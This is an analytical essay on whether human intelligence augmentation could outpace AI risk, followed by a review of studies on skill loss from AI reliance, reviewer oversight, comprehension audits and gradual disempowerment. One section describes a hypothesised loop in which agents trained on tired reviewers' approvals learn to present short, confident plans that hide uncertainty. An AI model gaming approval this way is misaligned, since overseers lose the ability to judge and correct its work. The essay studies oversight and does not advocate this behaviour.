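In the essay that argues the other side, Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he can think of why augmentation might increase the risk from AI. He doesn't believe all of them, but says some give him real pause.

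The most serious concern is that augmentation would speed up AI research, especially the search for fundamentally new methods, because that search depends on difficult ideas and is less limited by money and computing power than large training runs are. People can also do this work on ordinary computers, which makes it hard to detect, so a halt enforced by inspecting data centres might not stop it. Augmented researchers could therefore weaken the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares think augmentation needs.

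Augmentation would probably help regulation less. Most legislators and voters who are already adults would not be augmented, and they need time to hear about the danger, think it over and negotiate. Companies might also recruit augmented people to lobby against new rules.

Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment research would benefit less from extra ability than AI development would. AI developers can run many experiments in parallel and combine the ideas that work. In his view, most important alignment problems will appear only in systems that don't exist yet, and much of the progress consists of learning why a kind of solution can't work. Alignment also requires patience and humility, which IQ tests don't measure. AI development benefits from large numbers of fairly able people, while alignment needs a few extraordinary ones. Widespread embryo selection, which adds only a few IQ points, might therefore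 help AI development more than safety.

Even if augmentation sped up alignment research and AI development equally, that wouldn't be enough. Suppose alignment needs another 40 years of research and dangerous AI another 20. Doubling the speed of both would cut these to 20 and 10 years, so alignment would still come too late. To finish first, alignment research would have to speed up more than twice as much as AI development.

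Even if Benson-Tilsen is right that safety needs more ideas than building advanced AI does, increasing human ability might not make people safer. Alignment's need for more ideas is also a reason to expect it to be solved only after advanced AI is built. His case is much stronger if AI development has stopped, because alignment researchers would then have time to use any extra ability.

The careers of very able people today give some idea of what augmented people might do. A reader of the essay points out that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk. That figure assumes a worldwide average of 100. With an average of 90, it would be about 1 million, and the field's 600 researchers would still make up fewer than one in 1,600 of them. The field had few paid jobs, so the comparison exaggerates how little such people care, but it is evidence against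 the hope that ability alone leads people to work on the problem.

Benson-Tilsen agrees that the culture in which augmented children grow up would matter a lot. He adds that if society steers able people into dangerous work, fixing society is another hard problem that needs more brainpower. That may be true, but augmented people could be drawn into the same dangerous work before society is fixed.

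### What ten years would be worth

Suppose that augmentation does work and that people could have its benefits in 40 years instead of 50. The head start makes a difference only if dangerous AI would have arrived in the ten years between. Let h be the chance that it arrives in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − h)ⁿ, so the head start reduces the risk by

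(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰.

| Yearly chance that dangerous AI arrives | Chance it hasn't arrived by year 40 | Chance it hasn't arrived by year 50 | Gain from the head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 6.4 points |
| 2% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 |

The gain is never much more than 8 points. If the yearly chance is very low, dangerous AI probably won't arrive during those ten years, and if the chance is high, dangerous AI will probably have arrived long before then.

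Benson-Tilsen's *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) accounts for the time that research takes. He assumes that nothing useful happens for 20 years after an augmentation method becomes available. The augmented people then work through ten successive stages of research, which take two years each on average. With a yearly chance of 5%, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 reduces the risk by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in 10 years instead of 15 reduces it by 1.8. At 3%, having it in 10 years instead of 15 reduces the risk by 3.1 points. At 10%, having it in 5 years instead of 10 reduces the risk by only about 0.4 points.

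Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction can matter, because lowering the risk by one percentage point is equivalent, on average, to saving about 80 million of the people alive now.

However, both calculations assume that the remedy always works and that dangerous AI always leads to disaster without it. If each assumption has an independent 50% chance of being true, the 5.2 points in the table shrink to 1.3. The calculations also assume that augmentation doesn't affect when dangerous AI arrives. If augmented researchers raised the yearly chance from 5% to 6% from year 20 onwards, the chance of reaching year 40 safely would fall from 12.9% to 10.4%, a loss about half as large as the gain from the head start.

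A constant yearly chance is a poor assumption for 2026. Given METR's assessment of Anthropic's July models, the chance for this year was presumably small, but it should rise as models become more capable. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) expects AI to surpass people at everything in roughly five years unless something changes. If dangerous AI has an even chance of arriving within five years, the yearly chance is about 13% and the head start is worth 0.3 points.

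Benson-Tilsen wrote in *New cause area* in March 2026 that nobody should be more than, say, 80% confident that AI able to take over will arrive within 15 years. The evidence since then has mostly made a long wait look less likely. The speedups of 2026 also make a 40-year wait look less likely but don't rule it out.

Because the pace is uncertain, augmentation is more valuable than the most likely pace alone would suggest. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the yearly figure is 20% and a 20% chance that it is 3%. The average gain is then about 1.6 points, nearly all of it from the slower case. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon can therefore support augmentation in case it takes longer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues more generally that work aimed at slower scenarios can be just as worthwhile. But even its slow scenario has AI research fully automated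 by the end of 2045, when a child conceived in early 2027 would be 18.

Slowing AI has a much larger effect than speeding up augmentation. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 10%, getting the remedy in year 40 instead of year 50 raises the chance of reaching it safely by 1 percentage point. Cutting the yearly chance to 1% raises the chance of reaching year 40 safely from 1.5% to 67%, and also increases the gain from getting the remedy ten years sooner to 6.4 points. This supports the order that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, with the halt first.

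### Using AI to speed up the biology

AI might shorten the wait for smarter humans. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI built specifically for biotechnology could help, and Carlsmith mentions a narrow AI scientist that would help people develop brain emulation. A halt on AI development could exempt such systems.

AI can speed up laboratory work, but it can't make children grow up faster. If strong reprogenetics needs 10 years of research and the children need 20 to grow up, doing the research five times as fast shortens the total from 30 years to 22. Methods for adults would benefit more, because most of their delay is research. Brain emulation would also benefit more, and it is the method for which Carlsmith's worry about power is most serious.

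The exception could also weaken the halt, because inspectors would have to tell a biology model from a general one, and an AI able to solve the hardest problems in brain science might itself be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares share Benson-Tilsen's worry that half-finished brain research could help AI developers first.

One reader of *New cause area* would instead build a safe superintelligence first and then ask it to develop augmentation. That augmentation would come too late to help make the superintelligence safe, though people might well want it for other reasons.

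### Power, access and values

Yudkowsky and Soares picture a carefully chosen team of augmented researchers. Benson-Tilsen assumes that augmentation would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it would be largely unworkable and cause justified conflict. A small team would be easier to keep away from AI development, but its members might share the same blind spots, and society might trust them too much. Open access would spread power more widely but also supply AI companies with more able recruits.

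Even limited use of augmentation could change who holds the most demanding jobs. Suppose 1% of children gain 30 IQ points while everyone else still averages 100, with the usual spread in both groups. The number of people with an IQ above 145 would more than double, and about 54% of them would come from the augmented 1%. Above 160, the share would be 88%. Alignment research could have many more candidates, but a small group would also hold most of the places in any profession that selects for extreme ability. If only rich parents could afford augmentation, most of those places would go to their children.

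Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be cheap, legal and widely available, and to appear first in a liberal democracy. He hopes that if everyone becomes more able, the majority will be better at restraining the few who do dangerous things. A reader replies that Benson-Tilsen won't control how people use it. The reader argues that if Bulgarians embraced augmentation and Romanians banned it, history suggests that Bulgarians would come to treat Romanians as inferiors.

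Benson-Tilsen isn't very worried about this, because he expects augmented children to vary so much that no clear line would separate them from other people. That is plausible for small gains, since about a third of ordinary people would still score above the average augmented person if the gain were 6 points. But only about one in 2,300 would if the gain were 50 points, so the overlap he relies on would largely disappear if augmentation became as strong as he wants.

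The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* warns of a new era of eugenics, with more inequality, discrimination and conflict, and notes that more than 40 countries prohibit changing the genes of future children. Benson-Tilsen opposes eugenics and rejects pressuring parents for the supposed benefit of humanity. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, he tries to work out principles that would prevent such abuses, but says he probably can't be certain of covering them all. A government that believed human survival depended on augmented children would have a strong motive to ignore those principles. Disputes over augmentation could also distract governments from reaching an agreement on AI.

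Augmentation might change people's values as well as their ability. Benson-Tilsen suggests that the first parents to use a controversial technology may be unusually overconfident or willing to break rules, and may raise their children to be the same. Children who faced hostility for being augmented might care less about the society around them. A reader of *Genomic emancipation* fears that a cult or dictatorship would also choose children's personalities, for example to produce soldiers without empathy. This reader would discourage all research into the genetics of personality.

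Other people want more of that research. One reader of *New cause area* proposes free augmentation for people who also accept a voluntary change that makes them more compassionate, though somebody would have to decide what counts as an improvement. Benson-Tilsen illustrates the danger of raising ability alone with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child wouldn't do much harm if it also gained an adult's self-control, but would be a disaster without it. The gene-editing researcher in the online discussion says that genes affect personality through complicated interactions, so scientists would need more data than they do for intelligence. Parents may therefore be able to choose higher intelligence for their children long before they can do the same for kindness.

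## Loss of human skill and understanding through reliance on AI

Relying on AI could erode people's abilities within a few years, while biological augmentation would take decades to improve them. An assistant may help the researcher judge tonight's change better than she would alone, but relying on it may also leave her less prepared for a change next year that the assistant gets wrong.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the hardest cases to an operator. But the machines now do the routine work from which operators used to learn how the plant behaves. When the machines fail, somebody out of practice has to take over a process that is already going wrong. Bainbridge noticed that the first people to supervise automated plants had usually run plants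 by hand, and were using skills that their successors would have no chance to learn. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

An AI company could lose its ability to check AI work in several ways. A researcher who has debugged scoring code for ten years may get worse at it after leaving it to agents for two years. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, considers this deskilling the easiest harm of this kind to fix in principle, because people can start practising again. A colleague hired this year may never learn to debug such code, and his test scores won't show a decline because he never had the skill. Either may also approve a change without understanding it, however skilled they are. Willison (2026), a programmer, uses "cognitive debt" for what builds up when AI writes software faster than people can keep track of how it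 works.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments mostly study students and novices, while data from everyday use mostly come from people who already have the skill. We therefore know more about whether relying on AI keeps people from learning a skill than about whether it makes them lose one they already have.

### Learning with an assistant

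*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on how well software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Anthropic describes the 52 participants as mostly junior engineers who knew Python but not Trio, a library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features. One group had an AI assistant that would produce the correct code if asked, and the other had no AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

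The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill the researcher needed to find the timeout fault in the overnight change.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Minutes taken |
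|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

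The 12 people who used the assistant to understand the work averaged about 69% on the quiz, as high as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more skilled or more curious. The quiz also came minutes after the task, and nobody tested whether the gap lasted.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports similar evidence from an experiment with logic puzzles. When AI help cost less to request, people asked for it more, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Their later skill was more closely related to how much reasoning they still did themselves than to how often they asked for help. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people did better with generative AI but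 had no advantage after losing access, and sometimes did worse.

The best-known study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The more help people had, the weaker the connections were between brain areas. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just produced, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

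*Brainrot* (2026) counts this among the findings that suggest a risk of cognitive decline. But lower brain activity while a machine writes the essay need not mean the brain is damaged. Only 18 people came back for a final session in which users of ChatGPT had to write without it, far too few to settle whether any effect persists. The quotation result is firmer, and it is relevant to oversight because it shows that people can submit a text under their own name without taking much of it in.

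### Experienced people who stop practising

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without the software, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

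Something other than lost skill could have caused the fall. *Brainrot* describes the study as randomised, but the comparison between before and after was not randomised. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published criticisms: the two sets of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and doctors found about as many advanced growths as before. The centres also did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

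Other colonoscopy studies suggest the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with the software later did better colonoscopies, though the study compared only six doctors. Sinonquel's editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a study at a single Japanese centre a reassuring signal. Software that marks a growth on the screen shows a trainee what to look for, which may teach more than an assistant that supplies finished code.

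Some programmers also feel that they are learning. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI newly lets them do. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and developers reported picking up new skills. These are their own impressions, and people are poor judges of this. *A minimal dynamical model* recounts experiments in which people using ChatGPT scored better on logic questions but overestimated how well they had done.

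*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that the field evidence for deskilling amounts to one contested study, the example of aviation, and some small or correlational findings, and that earlier technologies mostly give reason to expect the opposite. That seems fair for experienced people, but the evidence that novices learn less when they hand over the whole task to AI is much stronger.

A company would notice that loss late. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that AI takes over the simple tasks junior developers used to learn from, such as fixing small bugs, and that a developer whose training suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until 2030 to 2035. AI companies now rely on reviewers who learned to program by hand, much as the first automated plants relied on former manual operators.

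### How much a reviewer has to understand

People can safely give up many skills. Few programmers can write the raw machine instructions that their programs turn into, and nobody considers them unfit to review software. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask what a person has to keep for their approval to mean anything, and call that minimum the cognitive integrity threshold. Below it, they describe oversight as empty, because the person can still approve or reject work but couldn't find a fault or recover from one. They divide the minimum into three abilities:

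- Verification is finding errors in an answer instead of accepting it because it reads well.
- Reconstruction is working out, without AI and under time pressure, how the parts of the task depend on one another.
- Boundary awareness is recognising that evidence is missing and the work should stop.

In their view, being strong in one ability can't make up for lacking another. A reviewer might understand every function in the overnight change and still not realise that nobody had tested what happens after a timeout, and that missing test is a reason to hold the change back.

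Lin and colleagues would test these abilities without AI help, for example by planting a bug and asking the reviewer to diagnose it. This differs from testing for automation bias, because a reviewer can distrust everything an assistant writes and still be unable to tell which parts are wrong.

They expect oversight to fail suddenly, because AI makes up for the missing understanding until something unusual happens. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes and 10 are faulty. If a good reviewer catches nine of them, 99.9% of the changes that go through are sound. If a reviewer who has lost the skill catches only one, the figure is 99.1%. A manager would hardly notice the difference, although nine times as many faults get through. More accurate agents would make the decline even harder to see and give reviewers fewer faults to learn from.

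Lin and colleagues offer no experiment showing that oversight collapses at a particular point, and the arithmetic above also holds if skill declines gradually. They also don't say how high the threshold is for any given job. A company could still set a pass mark, as driving examiners do, even though no sharp line separates safe drivers from unsafe ones.

The right pass mark also depends on what the AI is allowed to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that if automated checks and limited permissions keep a system's important actions within bounds people can assess, people can govern it without reviewing every action or understanding every computation. A reviewer needs to understand much less about an agent that can only edit a test copy than about one that can change how the company scores its models.

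### Supervision that weakens the supervisor

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. Agents ask for permission repeatedly, and because almost every request is harmless, people stop reading the requests closely. They also do less of the underlying work and lose track of what the agent is doing. When a dangerous request arrives, they are inattentive and out of practice.

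Mitchell and colleagues add that this could affect the models too. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of what they do. A tired reviewer may approve a short, confident plan more readily than one that lists uncertainties, so training on approvals would favour short, confident plans. Reviewers would then have less to examine and would approve even more readily. A reward model already learns the errors that its judges share, and this loop would increase those errors with each round of training. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential loop and have not shown it in a deployed system.

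Their remedies include regular practice without AI, rotating people between tasks, and having work approved by people who don't gain from approving it. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Twenty planted errors would usually be enough to tell a good reviewer from a poor one. A reviewer who catches 90% of such errors has about a 96% chance of finding at least 16 of the 20, while one who catches half has about a 0.6% chance. The exercise also gives reviewers practice at catching errors, which they get less of when an agent is reliable. However, managers could use the results to judge staff performance, and reviewers might learn to recognise planted errors better than real ones.

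Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while it is still working, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The developers who questioned their assistant about Trio show that some people already use AI without giving up understanding. But they had a quiz to prepare for, and a company that rewards only speed gives its staff little reason to ask such questions.

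Well-aligned agents may not need close supervision, but developers would need sound human judgements to build such agents and to know that they had succeeded.

### Certain results that nobody understands

Mathematics is a difficult case for the view that people must understand what they rely on. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal of mathematics.

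Suppose an AI writes a million-line proof of a famous conjecture, a proof checker accepts every line, and no mathematician can explain why the conjecture is true. Anyone who can read the theorem's statement can still safely use the theorem, even though nobody could reconstruct the argument. Lin and colleagues' threshold would be too demanding here, because the checker does the verifying and its reliability doesn't decline with fatigue or lack of practice.

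Mathematicians would still lose some understanding, because they study proofs partly to find methods that solve other problems, and a proof nobody can follow may settle one question without helping with the next. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues more generally that a stored answer remains only a resource until people can connect it to what they know and can do. Students also become mathematicians by working on unsolved problems. If AI solves most of those first, fewer people may learn to judge whether a formal definition captures the intended concept. People still have to make that judgement when machines check the proofs, so the loss of understanding could eventually make those proofs less safe to rely on.

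The loss may be temporary. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to work through nearly 2,000 cases. Many mathematicians disliked the proof because it gave them little insight, but research on the subject continued. An AI that can find a proof may also be able to explain it, perhaps more patiently than a human author would. The signatories' complaint applies most strongly to a company that announces the answer and moves on to the next famous problem.

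Such certainty is rare in safety research, because nobody can yet state its goal precisely enough for a program to check whether it has been met. A company that wants to rely on safety research done by AI therefore has more reason to find out whether its own staff understand it.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose that outsiders examine an AI company's staff on their own projects. A comprehension audit would work as follows:

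1. Auditors who have spent long enough inside the company to know its systems choose a piece of work, such as a new dataset, a change to training or an experiment and its conclusions. It may include hundreds of agent runs.
2. They study it and then call in the people responsible, with too little notice for anyone to catch up on what they don't know.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or to answer.
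4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail.
5. After a fail, the company stops developing the work and pauses the release of any system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team shows that it understands. Repeated failures would suspend that unit's right to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases.

The team has to know the design, the code's behaviour and the reasons for its decisions in depth, and be familiar with the results. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can. A pass therefore shows only that people understand how they built the model.

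One of the paper's fictional examples closely resembles the timeout fault. A team has built a program that ranks experimental models and promotes the best. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team's leader answers that the program leaves it out. But the code fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first. The team doesn't know whether that has ever happened, and it fails the audit even though people had reviewed every change to the code. In a second example, an engineer dismisses an odd test result for a poor reason but can explain what was done and why. That team passes because the audit tests understanding and leaves bad scientific judgement to other checks.

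An audit could miss the fault in the overnight change. Only one team member has to be able to answer each question, so two people might each describe one of the functions correctly without noticing that the functions don't fit together.

Auditors would check only a sample. If a share f of the company's projects would fail, n random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of the projects would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' initial training. That is roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit, which a large AI company could easily afford, though the delays after a failure would cost much more.

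One reason for audits is that people seem to be reviewing code less closely. Bodkin and colleagues counted the comments human reviewers left on changes to public AI projects. The table combines their monthly figures, and the numbers per change are calculated from them.

| Changes to public AI projects | Share a person reviewed | Lines per reviewed change | Comments per reviewed change | Comments per 1,000 lines |
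|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, early 2024 | 77% | 366 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| No detected AI use, June 2026 | 79% | 603 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use, June 2026 | 71% | 772 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Very high-volume accounts, June 2026 | 20% | 732 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Among ordinary accounts, people still review most changes and write only about a quarter fewer comments on each one. Comments per line have more than halved, mainly because the changes have grown. Reviewers may be giving each change roughly as much attention as before, even though it contains more. The drop could also be harmless, because the counts include automatically generated files that need little discussion. Human review fell most among accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a quarter, where people reviewed about half the changes in early 2024. In projects active throughout the study, though, people still reviewed 44% of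 these accounts' changes in June 2026.

Comments are an indirect measure of attention, which is itself an indirect measure of understanding. The data also come from public projects, which may differ from the leading companies' private work. The data are a reason to try audits at those companies, but they can't show what the audits would find.

Bodkin and colleagues discuss several ways audits could fail. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may avoid giving bad grades, so the company shouldn't choose them. Staff may cram for the audit, or may fear blame for systems they never had time to understand. The proposal therefore forbids punishing individuals and puts an executive in charge of fixing each failure. A company in a close race might weaken the rules when a failure threatens a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to give outside evaluators access like an employee's,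 but neither commitment covers testing what staff understand. Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that people need to understand the work even if another AI can review it, because nobody has shown AI review to be adequate without human understanding. Their argument would be weaker if AI reviewers had a long record of catching planted faults that people miss. Even then, a person would have to understand enough to choose the faults and judge the record.

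### Institutions that no longer need people

Audits could preserve understanding inside a company, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might lose influence over society even if every AI did what its users asked. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI does the work, fights the wars and earns most of the taxable income, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

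This can happen without any AI scheming, because each decision to delegate makes sense by itself. A ministry that lets AI draft its regulations gets them sooner, and a company that lets AI set its strategy may outcompete one that waits for its board to understand the strategy. People can normally use one institution to correct another, for example by voting for laws that restrain companies. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people's influence could weaken in the economy, politics and culture at the same time, so that influence in one could not make up for its loss in the others.

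Loss of skill would make the process harder to reverse. If the ministry's adviser has relied on AI briefings for ten years, and his younger colleagues have never worked without them, the ministry may keep its legal right to overrule the AI but have nobody who could say what to do instead.

Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison. Governments funded by oil revenue need less from their citizens, and many are unresponsive to what citizens want. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a new source of income.

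Critics of the argument can point out that people don't need to be useful to have power. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly don't work, yet governments are careful not to offend them. Shareholders can dismiss a manager whose business they couldn't run. These examples are reassuring about job losses, but pensioners and shareholders rely on human judges, police and other officials, who can refuse an unlawful order. If AI filled those posts too, people's legal protection would depend on how developers had built it and whom it obeyed.

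A stronger reply is that aligned AI would help people notice the problem. Anyone could ask an assistant whether a policy was reducing their influence and how to respond, and might get better advice than most citizens have ever had. This would help most where people can act together. But voters and ministries would each have assistants serving them, so even perfectly obedient AI would not decide which of them should prevail. And if companies that keep people in charge all lose business to those that don't, good advice to each company won't change the outcome without a rule that binds them all.

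Kulveit and colleagues don't show how likely this is, and some of it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. People have handed over arithmetic, navigation and most farm work to machines without losing control of their governments. AI would be different because it could also take over deciding whether the handover had gone too far. An institution can check whether it has reached that point much as a company can check a reviewer. For example, a ministry could have its staff make a few real decisions each year without AI, then see whether they can explain those decisions and would know how to reverse one that AI had made.
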